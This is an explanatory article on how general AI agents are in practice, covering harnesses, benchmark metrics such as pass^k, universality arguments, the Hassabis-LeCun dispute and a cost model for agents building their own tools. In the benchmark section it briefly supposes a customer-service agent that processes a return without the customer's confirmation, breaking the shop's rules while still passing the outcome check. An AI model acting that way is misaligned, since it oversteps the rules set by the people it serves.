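# How General AI Agents Are in Practice: The Cost of Making Tools and the Trade-off Between Breadth and Reliability

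## What a general agent is and how its generality is judged

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through software, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. A language model alone takes in and returns text, but inside an agent it can also open files, run commands, query a database or fill in a web form. It continues until it finishes the job or reaches some limit. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and research, and often describe them as general-purpose. This label has some basis, because an agent that can write and run programs could seemingly build whatever a task requires. But writing a program costs money, checking it costs more, and either step can go wrong. Whether an agent is "general" therefore depends a good deal on how the speaker defines and measures generality.

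Much of the software that uses a language model is not an agent. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, developers fix the order of the steps in code, and the model carries out some of them. For example, a program that translates, summarises and then files every incoming email is a workflow. In an agent, the model chooses the order of the steps, which helps when nobody can predict how many a task will need.

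### The parts of an agent

The language model at the centre of an agent interprets the request and plans what to do. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this model the backbone. The prompts, tools, memory and control logic that connect the model to its task make up the harness, which some sources call the "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (2026) credits the popularity of the recent slogan "agent = model + harness" to a series of posts in early 2026 from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Claude Code, a programming product, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

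A harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back to it, when checks run and when the agent stops, among other things (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) reduces these to four conditions and holds that all four are necessary. Without a loop, the model answers once and stops. Without tools, it can neither look at nor change anything outside its own text. Without management of the context (the text a model can take in at once), old output piles up until the useful parts get lost. Without a control that works whether or not the model follows instructions, such as a cap on steps or a test run by ordinary code, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports having done. The case for context management looks weaker than the rest, since Macedo describes a system without it in his own test as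 "brittle on long tasks", and many tasks are short.

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the language model. The model writes the function's name and inputs, such as a calculator call with "2+2" as its input, and the harness runs the program and returns the output. Tools vary widely in breadth. A calculator only does arithmetic, while a command line accepts any command, including one that runs a program the model has just written.

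A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. In the format that Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced, a skill is a folder with an instruction file. At the start, the harness shows the model only the skill's name and description. The model opens the full instructions if they look relevant, and any further files only if it needs them, so a large library of skills takes up little of the model's context until the agent uses it. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a tool as a contract and a skill as advice. The harness can check a tool call before running it and refuse a malformed one, but the model may read a skill and still misjudge how much weight to give its instructions. Tools and skills overlap in practice because a skill's folder can hold scripts that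 the agent runs as tools.

### One task through the loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the harness of the company's programming agent, places the loop "at the heart of every AI agent". An invented example shows how the loop works.

Suppose a laboratory has sixty files from an old weighing machine, in a format the manufacturer has abandoned, and a user wants the final weight from each file in a spreadsheet. Nobody has supplied a tool for this format. The harness sends the backbone model the request and a list of the available tools, which are a file opener and a command line. The model replies with a call to open the first file. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the context. The result is a few lines of garbled header followed by rows of numbers separated by semicolons. The model chooses its next step based on this result, and it has three options.

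It can work by hand, opening each file, reading the numbers as text and copying out the last weight. This needs no programming and handles irregular files well. But it takes sixty separate readings, each of which uses tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and price a model's work) and could introduce a miscopied digit. Anthropic similarly notes that a model that sorts a list by writing it out in order costs far more than one that runs a sorting program.

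The agent can use a general tool. The model writes a single command that finds the last row of numbers in every file and prints the weight. If the files share a layout, the task takes one or two turns of the loop. But the command isn't saved, so the agent will have to work out the layout again when sixty more files arrive next month.

Or it can write a new tool, a small program that takes a file name, returns the weight with its unit, and reports an error if the file does not match the expected layout. A careful agent would test the program on a few files it had read directly, then save it with a description so that a later run can find it. This option takes the most effort at first, so it makes sense only if enough files follow. The tool's break-even number is the number of uses at which it has saved as much effort as it took to make.

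Developers face the same choice. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* describes Claude repeatedly writing the same script to apply the company's styling, which is a good sign that someone should save the script. *ASTER* (2026) describes a toolkit for research on planets outside the solar system. Its developers built a dedicated tool for one kind of plot, but came to prefer having the agent write the plotting code itself, guided by a skill, because a plot involves too many style choices to fit into a function's inputs. For running their simulation model they kept a dedicated tool, which they consider far more reliable and efficient. This is one team's judgement about its own work, but the reasoning applies elsewhere. Developers can build a fixed tool for a step that recurs in the same form and let the agent write code for steps that vary.

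The agent sees the real result of each step in the loop, so it can notice its mistakes. But a mistake it misses can carry into later steps. If the agent reads the weight from the wrong column at step two, every row of the spreadsheet will be wrong at step nine. Anthropic lists compounding errors and higher costs as drawbacks of letting a model direct its own work.

### Three meanings of "general"

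An agent is universal in principle if it could do any computable task given unlimited time, memory and attempts. There is a strong case that an agent with a command line qualifies, because it can write any program. That case holds even if the agent would get most of the sixty weights wrong on any attempt someone would pay for.

Generality can also mean the ability to learn new tasks, through examples, instructions, practice or further training. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a generalizable framework from a generalizable agent. A framework is generalizable if, combined with training data for any given kind of task, it produces an agent that does well at that kind of task. Their examples include ReAct, a widely used pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. But an agent produced by a generalizable framework may not itself be general. If it was trained on household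 chores, it may be very bad at booking flights until somebody supplies training data for that too. Agents can also learn without any training, by saving a skill or a tool for later use, but whether this helps depends on the quality of what they saved.

In the third sense, an agent is general if it is already competent at many tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a five-level scale of this competence by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The levels run from mastery of one task, such as a single game, through mastery of a family of related tasks, several different domains, and most domains of human cognitive work, to mastery of all such domains. Such competence does not require universality. An office assistant with two hundred well-made tools and no way to run code could rank fairly high, while a weak model with a command line would rank near the bottom despite being universal in principle.

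The scale doesn't specify how often an agent must succeed at a task to have "mastered" it, or at what cost. Practical generality is the range of tasks an agent completes at a stated reliability and within a stated cost. The same agent may have a wide range for a user who will accept a 50% success rate at $20 a task, and a very narrow one for a user who needs 99% at 20 cents. Without both figures, a claim about how general an agent is has no definite meaning. Zhang and colleagues come close to this standard by asking developers to place each claim on a map of domains and tasks (web, then travel, then ticket booking) and attach a guarantee, such as completing bookings on at least 80% of airline websites without human help, though their example doesn't include a cost.

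### How researchers score agents

Researchers usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, and the state of the world when the trial ends the outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) score outcomes in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. They wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct, and they also check that the agent told the customer what the customer needed to know. This method is quick and objective, but it can pass a bad trial. For example, an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's rules but still leaves the database in the correct state.

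Any score from such a test belongs to the model and the harness together. For that reason Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, vary the model, the harness and the benchmark separately. (Software that runs a benchmark also goes by the name "evaluation harness", which is a different thing from the harness inside an agent.)

The simplest score is the success rate, the share of trials that succeed, averaged over the tasks. It hides a lot. Take two imaginary agents, A and B. Agent A always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B has an even chance on every task, every time. Two further measures pull them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. For three attempts:

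| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@3 (at least one success) | 50% | 87.5% |
| Pass^3 (three successes out of three) | 50% | 12.5% |

Which measure matters depends on the use. A programmer who can test each proposed fix and discard the bad ones cares about pass@k, and would choose B. For an agent that serves customers, a shop needs a high pass^k, so it would choose A if it could keep A away from the tasks that A always fails. Pass^k can fall steeply as k grows, even for a decent agent. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per trial has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

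To estimate pass^k from real data, Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count the c successes, compute C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a, and average the results over tasks. With six successes in eight trials and k = 3, this gives 20/56, or about 36%. Cubing 6/8 instead gives 42%. That method overestimates pass^k on average because 6/8 is itself an estimate from a small sample.

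*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) criticizes averages more generally. A score that depends only on the mean rates two agents with the same mean equally, however different their profiles, and it cannot predict what happens when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes. The paper proposes ordering tasks by difficulty and checking whether an agent succeeds consistently up to some level and then fails, or whether its successes are scattered across the range. This seems right within one domain, but it is harder to apply across domains, because it isn't obvious whether changing a flight is more or less difficult than fixing a bug.

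Reliability, or how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks, needs its own measures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. Agent A scores 1 on every task and agent B scores 0. But an agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is only meaningful alongside a success rate. Pass^k avoids this problem because it is zero for an agent that always fails. Rabanser and colleagues also measure how much cost and time vary between runs, how well an agent copes with reworded requests and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Harm needs a separate measure because a success rate counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as the same failure.

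In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that a success rate is close to meaningless without the cost per task. When there is a way to check answers, a developer can raise the success rate just by letting the agent retry. They divide cost into a fixed part, which the developer pays once to tune an agent for a task, and a variable part, which the developer pays on every run. The cost of making a tool belongs to the fixed part. Because prices change, Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to publish token counts along with dollar figures so that anyone can recalculate the cost later.

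Cost comparisons must also include failed attempts. If an attempt costs $1 and agent B succeeds half the time, each success costs $2 on average, assuming that recognising failures costs nothing. On the tasks agent A cannot do, paying for more attempts will not produce a success.

### Four levels of generality, and tests that fit them

A score also depends on what the developers knew about the tasks beforehand. Kapoor and colleagues sorted 33 agent benchmarks into four levels by how general an agent each one seemed to be testing for. For each level, they specify what the benchmark must hold out, or keep from developers while they build the agent.

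| Level | What the test is about | What it must hold out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution-specific | One task under unchanging conditions, such as US grade-school maths problems | Further examples of the same sort |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that may alter its layout | Examples that differ from those the developers saw |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks |
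| General-purpose | Tasks across different domains | Whole domains |

The more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what its developers worked with. Kapoor and colleagues found that only 3 of 18 domain-general benchmarks and none of the 3 general-purpose ones met this standard. They often had to guess which level of generality a benchmark's makers intended, but they also gave credit for holdouts that the makers had only promised.

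Their main case is an agent called STeP, which at the time led the ranking on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. STeP's developers had written procedures for the benchmark's particular tasks. To visit a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, the agent added "/user/" and the user's name to the web address. This works until the site changes its address format, which never happens in WebArena. So the score overstates how well the agent would do the same tasks on a live site, and it is a poor guide to tasks on other sites, where the procedures would not apply. Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse STeP's developers of cheating, since the developers had set out to handle a known list of tasks. But a buyer would be mistaken to read the ranking as a measure of skill at using the web.

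Conversely, a good average over ten domains is poor evidence that an agent will suit an airline that needs one task done thousands of times a day, because the agent may have scored well in the other nine domains and poorly in the airline's.

Kapoor and colleagues doubted that general-purpose tests are needed, since adding up the results of several domain-general ones might be enough. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to think otherwise. Its benchmark, General AgentBench, puts the tools for every domain into one pool and does not label tasks by domain. In a separate programming test, the agent can tell from the available tools what kind of task is coming. With a single pool, it has to work that out and find the right tools among many irrelevant ones, as it would in ordinary use. However, a shared pool does not hold out any domains. If developers have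 already tuned their agents for programming and web search, a test that mixes the two cannot show how those agents would do in a field they were not prepared for.

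## Why an agent that can write programs is universal in principle, and what that leaves out

The idea that one device could do anything computable is older than electronic computers. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Different tables give machines for different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting names. Turing showed that a single machine can do what any of the others does by reading a description of that machine and its input from the tape, then imitating it step by step. Computer scientists call this a universal machine, and the description it reads is a program.

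Nobody has since found a more powerful model of computation, as *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out. One universal machine can also simulate another by using a translation program, whose length is the same whatever it translates. So the choice of programming language makes little difference to what a computer can do. An ordinary laptop is also a universal machine, except that its memory is finite.

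The argument about agents takes a few more steps:

1. A computer can run any program, as long as time and memory hold out.
2. An agent with a command line and somewhere to save files can write a program, run it and read the result.
3. For every computable task, some program does it, because that is what "computable" means.
4. So for every computable task, there is something the agent could write that would do it.

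This seems right, but there are some well-defined tasks that no program can do. Turing also proved that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. Missing information is a more ordinary obstacle. If the old weighing machine never recorded whether its weights were in grams or ounces, no program can recover the unit from the files.

The conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, because none of the steps depends on how capable the model is. A generator of random characters connected to a command line could also, with enough luck, write any program. In both cases, the universality comes from the computer. Even very simple systems can be universal. One example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own current colour and those of its two neighbours.

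### Direct and indirect reach

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between the direct and indirect reach of an intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, describes his comparison of several forms that a greater-than-human intelligence might take. One thinks as people do but much faster, another consists of many smaller minds working together, and another thinks better rather than faster. They differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually produce the others.

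The terms also apply to ordinary agents. An agent's direct reach is what it can do with the model and tools it already has, and its indirect reach is what it could do by first building something else. Copying sixty weights out of sixty files is within the direct reach of most agents. Copying sixty thousand weights out of as many files is infeasible by hand, but it is within the indirect reach of an agent that can write a program to do it.

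The universality argument is only about indirect reach, and "eventually" can mean a very long time. Two agents can have the same indirect reach even if one needs an afternoon to build what the task requires and the other needs a century.

### The cost of finding the right program

Step 3 guarantees that a suitable program exists without telling anyone which one it is. In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to find it that requires no knowledge of the task beyond a means of checking answers. His universal search runs all possible programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more of the computer's time. A program that is *l* bits long gets a share of 2^−*l*, so each extra bit halves its share. (The programs have to use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole.)

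Suppose some program of length *l* solves the problem in *t* steps, including the time to check its answer. It gets about one step in every 2^*l*, so it will have finished by the time the whole search has taken

2^*l* × *t* steps.

This result is remarkable because the factor 2^*l* depends on the program and not on the size of the problem. As problems of one kind grow, Levin's search stays within a constant factor of the best program for them. But that constant is usually too large to be practical. It is about a million for a 20-bit program, which a laptop can handle, and about 10^30 for a 100-bit program. If the 100-bit program needs a thousand steps, a computer that runs a billion billion steps a second would take around 40 million years to find it. A hundred bits is only twelve or thirteen characters of ordinary text, and a program that reads the weighing machine's files would probably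 need several hundred characters.

No practical agent searches like this. A backbone model learns from large amounts of existing code which programs are likely to suit which requests. If it has a probability *q* of writing a working program on each independent attempt, it needs 1/*q* attempts on average. Choosing a 100-bit program by coin flips gives a *q* of 2^−100, which means about 10^30 attempts, while a model that gets the program right half the time needs two. The factor of 10^30 comes from searching without any information about the task, and an agent avoids it to the extent that its model has such information. *q* may be close to 1 for a common file format, but it may be tiny for a task unlike anything in the training data, even though the agent is universal.

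Breaking a program into parts also shortens the search. If a 100-bit program splits into ten 10-bit pieces and the agent can check each piece separately, blind search needs about 10 × 2^10 tries, or roughly ten thousand, instead of 10^30. This is one reason it matters that an agent sees the result of each step before choosing the next.

However, this only works if the agent can check its program. The laboratory's agent can compare its program's output with a few files it has read directly. But an agent that writes a program to predict which patients will relapse within five years may have to wait five years to find out whether the program works, unless someone has kept old records to test it on.

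### A definition of intelligence with no limit on computation

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, with the total reward in any environment capped at 1. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, added up with more weight on simple environments:

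Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over all computable environments that satisfy the cap. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment has about a thousandth the weight of a 10-bit one.

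Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, has very little intelligence by this measure. Chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others, including trivial ones. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can compute K in general.

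The formula deliberately contains no term for computing time or memory, and the environment waits for the agent's next move, however long that takes. Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if such limits are a fact of nature, every real agent is subject to them anyway, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They would even count an impossibly large table of prepared answers as intelligent, provided it performed well.

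The rat example is fairly persuasive about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't help someone choosing an agent, who has to pay for the computation. Legg and Hutter do treat efficiency as an important goal in its own right, and they return to it when they consider how to turn the definition into a usable test. They suggest, among other things, replacing K with another measure of Levin's, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. That sum, *l* + log₂ *t*, is the logarithm of the search time 2^*l* × *t* above.

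The weights also limit the measure's practical use. Environments with short descriptions dominate the sum, but an airline's refund rules need a long one because they are full of exceptions and dates that people at the airline chose. That environment contributes almost nothing to the total, so an agent could have very high universal intelligence and still handle refunds badly.

### The dispute over whether brains are general

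In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disagreed about whether human intelligence is general. Hassabis posted on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which also reports Hassabis's side.

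Goldfeder and colleagues describe Hassabis and Musk as holding that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take the first to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and the second, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task given the resources. They say humans can do neither. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

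Programs of limited length can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Consider tasks that require a yes or no answer for every possible 20-bit input. There are 1,048,576 such inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such tasks. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes. Even if each program solved a different task, together they would solve less than one task in 2^48,575.

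But nearly all the tasks they miss have no pattern at all. The shortest description of such a task is roughly the whole list of its answers, and a user who could write that out would not need an agent. Legg and Hutter likewise note that most long strings of ones and zeros have no description much shorter than themselves. So although they can do only a sliver of all tasks, the size of that sliver is a poor guide to how many useful tasks a person or an agent can do.

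Chess is a better example for Goldfeder and colleagues, since people care about it. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, yet he is far worse than a good chess program. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. They also remark that writing a program much stronger than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult. This somewhat weakens the example, because an ordinary programmer can then produce superhuman chess indirectly. It would be strange to say that the programmer plays chess well. It is less strange to say this of an agent, because the program it writes becomes one of its tools, and a user who wants a good move gets one whether the agent or the program finds it.

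The two sides are therefore partly talking about different things. Hassabis's claim, as his opponents Goldfeder and colleagues report it, is about what a brain could learn with all the resources it needed, while theirs is about what it can learn with the resources it has. Both claims could be true, but anyone paying for an agent's work faces the limited resources that Goldfeder and colleagues describe.

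### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a literally general intelligence is infeasible, partly on the basis of the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready (1997). The theorem is roughly that every search method does equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is given the same weight. So a method that does better than others on some problems must do worse than them on other problems.

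An example from Legg and Hutter helps show why. In an intelligence test, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and must give the next one. Most answer 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. In a world where all continuations from 1 to 100 were equally common, guesses of 10 and 58 would each be right one time in a hundred. The first four numbers would carry no information about the fifth, so no method of learning from them could beat any other.

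The real world isn't like that, and people who bet on simple patterns tend to do well. Legg and Hutter answered the objection on this ground in 2007. They wrote that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence because they did not weight all environments equally. They allowed that some other theorem might limit computable agents, but they knew of none.

That seems a good reply to the theorem, though not to the broader charge of infeasibility. Nobody can run the agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right that strong performance in every computable environment is beyond finite resources. They are also right that a learner needs some assumption about the problems it will meet. But the theorem doesn't establish that the assumption has to be narrow. The assumption that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, for example,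 covers a great deal of physics, accounting and programming.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from planning has a similar weakness. They cite results showing that planning a sequence of actions can become intractable in the worst case, and infer that there is no reason to expect breadth across arbitrary environments to take little computation. A specialised agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting what it handles, but a broad agent may rarely meet them either, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning is possible in practice.

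### Whether breadth dilutes effort

They also argue, without using a theorem, that a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. If a developer divides a fixed amount of training energy among more tasks, each task gets less, and with infinitely many tasks each gets nothing.

This counts the learning time for each task separately. Suppose that learning any one of ten office tasks from scratch takes 100 hours, but 80 of those hours go on skills that all ten share, such as reading instructions, doing arithmetic and using a spreadsheet. Learning the ten separately takes 1,000 hours. Learning them together takes 80 + 10 × 20, or 280 hours, so training a generalist that can do all ten tasks takes slightly less time than training three specialists separately.

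The dilution argument holds under other assumptions. If the list of tasks is infinite, each new task still adds 20 hours, so the total eventually exceeds any finite budget. Tasks can also interfere with each other, so that learning one makes the system worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues describe this interference, but they also grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. The argument therefore counts against doing literally everything. Whether it also counts against doing fifty kinds of office work depends on how much those tasks share, which researchers have to measure.

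Goldfeder and colleagues' favourite example of specialisation is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They say that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold the laundry, which is hard to dispute. But an agent can use AlphaFold without containing it, by calling it as a tool, as a biologist would. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend building the strongest specialists available and combining them where necessary. An agent that chooses among specialist tools, and occasionally writes a new one, fits that recommendation quite well. Its breadth then depends on whether it can find or make the right specialist without using too many resources.

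### Whether generality is all-or-nothing

Some writers on AI safety take the comparison with Turing machines much further and argue that generality is a threshold that a system has either crossed or not. A machine just short of universal differs in kind from a universal one, and they think the same is true of minds.

Their evidence is mainly human thought. People can form a model of almost anything, including things with no counterpart in their evolutionary past, such as quantum mechanics. They can also compress detail into larger units, so that a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. Pen and paper help when memory runs out. On this view, the remaining limits are limits of quantity. A system below the threshold can only recombine the procedures it already has, even if it has so many that it looks general from outside.

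One objection is that computers became universal decades ago without becoming intelligent. Defenders of the threshold answer that universality is necessary but not sufficient, because a general mind also needs a way of planning that can use any model it forms. That is fair, but it doesn't show that ability would jump sharply once a system had both. Programs that approximate AIXI have such a planning method, and the best-known one learned noughts and crosses and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man, which is far short of general intelligence.

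The defenders also concede that a newly general system might be weak at first, because its general part might have little computing power and rarely be used. Most of what would matter to a user therefore depends on more than universality. An early home computer and a modern data centre are equally universal, but people would pay far more for an hour on the data centre. Even if there is a real threshold in how minds work, an agent just above it could complete fewer tasks on a given budget than an agent just below it that has a large stock of ready-made procedures. The threshold would matter most for tasks with no close precedent, but the defenders admit that on those tasks it is very hard to tell from outside whether a system is inventing something or recombining what it knows.

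### Learning and competence

A less dramatic approach starts by separating the ability to learn new tasks from existing competence, a distinction noted earlier. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that people call a child intelligent for the ability to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. In humans the two normally go together, but an expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two. A company trains a model and releases a fixed version, which can then work without learning anything.

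Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. This is close to indirect reach, and it likewise sets no limit on how long the development may take or how often it may fail. He usefully adds that the system that develops a capability need not be the one that ends up with it. When the laboratory's agent writes a program to read the weighing machine's files, its backbone model does not change. The new capability is in the saved program, which another agent can copy and use at once, even if that agent could never have written it.

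Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge AI by how fast it learns new tasks. That would measure learning in Drexler's sense, but it would miss competence the agent already has. An agent that starts with a good file reader doesn't need to learn how to read the laboratory's files, and it will probably finish before a cleverer agent that has to write a reader. If both keep their tools and the next job involves a format that neither has seen, the cleverer agent may well finish first.

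## What it costs an agent to make a tool

An agent that writes its own tool pays for more than the writing. For the laboratory with the old weighing machine, the costs come in roughly this order:

1. The agent has to notice that a program would do better than reading sixty files one by one.
2. It has to work out the file layout and write the program.
3. It has to test the program on files for which it knows the right answer, and somebody may have to supply those answers.
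4. It has to save the program with a description, and a later run has to find it.
5. Every use takes some computing time, plus the tokens for calling the tool and reading its result.
6. If the laboratory buys a second machine whose files have an extra column, the agent or a person has to repair the program.

Writing and testing are mostly one-off costs, while the agent pays for finding and running the tool every time.

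### The break-even number

Let *b* be the cost of one attempt to build and test the tool, and let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and the agent keeps trying until one succeeds, a working tool costs *b*/*q* on average.

Let *d* be the cost of doing the task once without the tool, and *u* the cost of using the tool once. Either way the result is sometimes wrong, so let *f*₀ be the failure rate without the tool, *f* the failure rate with it, and *L* the loss from one failure. A task done directly costs *d* + *f*₀*L* on average, and a task done with the tool costs *u* + *fL*. The difference is the saving per use, and dividing the cost of the tool by it gives the break-even number:

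N = (*b*/*q*) / (*d* − *u* + (*f*₀ − *f*)*L*)

In an invented example, an attempt to build a tool costs $9 and works 60% of the time, so a working tool costs $15 on average. Doing the task directly costs $2, using the tool costs $0.20, and a failure costs $20.

| Failure rate without the tool | Failure rate with the tool | Saving per use | Uses needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2% | $1.80 | 9 |
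| 2% | 8% | $0.60 | 25 |
| 2% | 11% | nothing | never |
| 8% | 2% | $3.00 | 5 |

Small differences in reliability matter a lot. At a failure rate of 11%, the tool would not be worth using even if it were free. Reliability matters even more when models are cheaper. Suppose token prices fall tenfold, so that *b*, *d* and *u* all shrink to a tenth while a failure still costs $20. The tool that fails 8% of the time previously recovered its build cost after 25 uses, but now it loses about a dollar on every use, because the tokens it saves are worth too little to cover the expected cost of its failures.

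The formula's main assumption is that the agent detects its failed builds. If it keeps its first attempt without checking, 40% of its tools will be bad. If a bad tool gives a wrong answer 30% of the time and a good one 2%, the average failure rate is 13.2%, and on average the tools are never worth building.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a failed attempt is often a sign that the task is too hard for the model and that further attempts will fail too. The formula leaves out repairs, which one can include by dividing the cost of each repair by the number of uses between repairs. A $6 repair every ten uses reduces the saving per use by $0.60 and raises the break-even number in the first row from 9 to 13. The agent also has to guess how often the task will come up again, which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

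### Who can spread the cost

Unlike the agent, a software company can divide the cost of building a tool among all its users. Suppose its engineers spend $15,000 on a file reader, a thousand times the cost of the agent's version. If each use still saves $1.80, it takes 8,334 uses to recover the cost, and ten thousand customers would exceed that by using the tool once each. A single customer with five such jobs would save only $9, so even the agent's $15 version isn't worth making for that customer alone.

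A company that makes a tool for many users can spread the work of building it across all their tasks. It can also test the tool far more, which lowers *f* for everyone. An agent working for one user can reuse a tool only when that user's tasks repeat, and tasks that still lack a tool tend to repeat seldom. This largely explains why developers equip agents for programming, web search and spreadsheets, and leave rarer work to whatever the agent can improvise.

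Some users repeat a task often enough to justify the cost of making a tool. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether an agent can replace repeated calls to a general model with a cheap, specialised solution, for workloads of 2.6 to 5.6 million items. At that scale, even a $1,000 build adds less than 0.05 cents per item. Agents that serve different users could also share their tools, but somebody would have to check that a tool made for one laboratory's files is safe to use on another's.

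### Noticing that a tool would help

In most tests of tool-making, the model is told to make a tool. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) instead lets the agent decide whether to make one. In its game, an agent has to open nine to eleven locked doors within a limited number of actions. Examining a door yields a random key, which the agent may already have, and a random shard. Shards of two particular types combine into a machine that produces the key to any door. The objects have arbitrary single-letter names so that the models cannot rely on games they know from training.

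An agent can win by collecting keys, but with ten doors it has 47 actions, which give it about an 81% chance of finding every key. Trying to get the machine is safer. With four types of shard, the agent has about a 99% chance of collecting them all in time, even if it tries every wrong pair first.

The researchers split the chance of winning, *S*, into parts:

*S* = *C* × *R* × *E* + *G*

*C* ("curiosity") is the chance that the agent ever holds the right two shards, *R* ("recognition") is the chance that it then builds the machine, and *E* ("efficiency") is the chance that it wins after building the machine. *G* is the chance of winning without the machine. Larger models generally did better on *C* and *E* but worse on *R*. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company.

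A second experiment tested only whether an agent could recognize a useful tool. The task was long division, and the agent had between 4 and 20 tools with uninformative names, one of which would return the answer. The smallest model in the Qwen3.5 family, with 2 billion parameters, found the useful tool in 29% of episodes, while the largest, with 27 billion, found it in 2%. The largest model still succeeded in 88% of episodes overall, compared with 46% for the smallest, because it could usually do the division itself.

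It is debatable whether this counts as a failure. If an agent can do a task reliably by hand, *d* is low, and if it also has no reason to expect similar tasks, searching for a tool is a waste. The better evidence of a problem comes from an older model, Qwen3 32B, which solved none of its 180 problems by hand and still found the tool only 6% of the time. When Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, its rate rose to 85%, and that of the largest Qwen3.5 model to 60%. So these models were able to search for a tool but mostly didn't unless they were told that one existed. Adding that sentence is an easy fix, but a developer can only do it honestly if they know that a useful tool exists.

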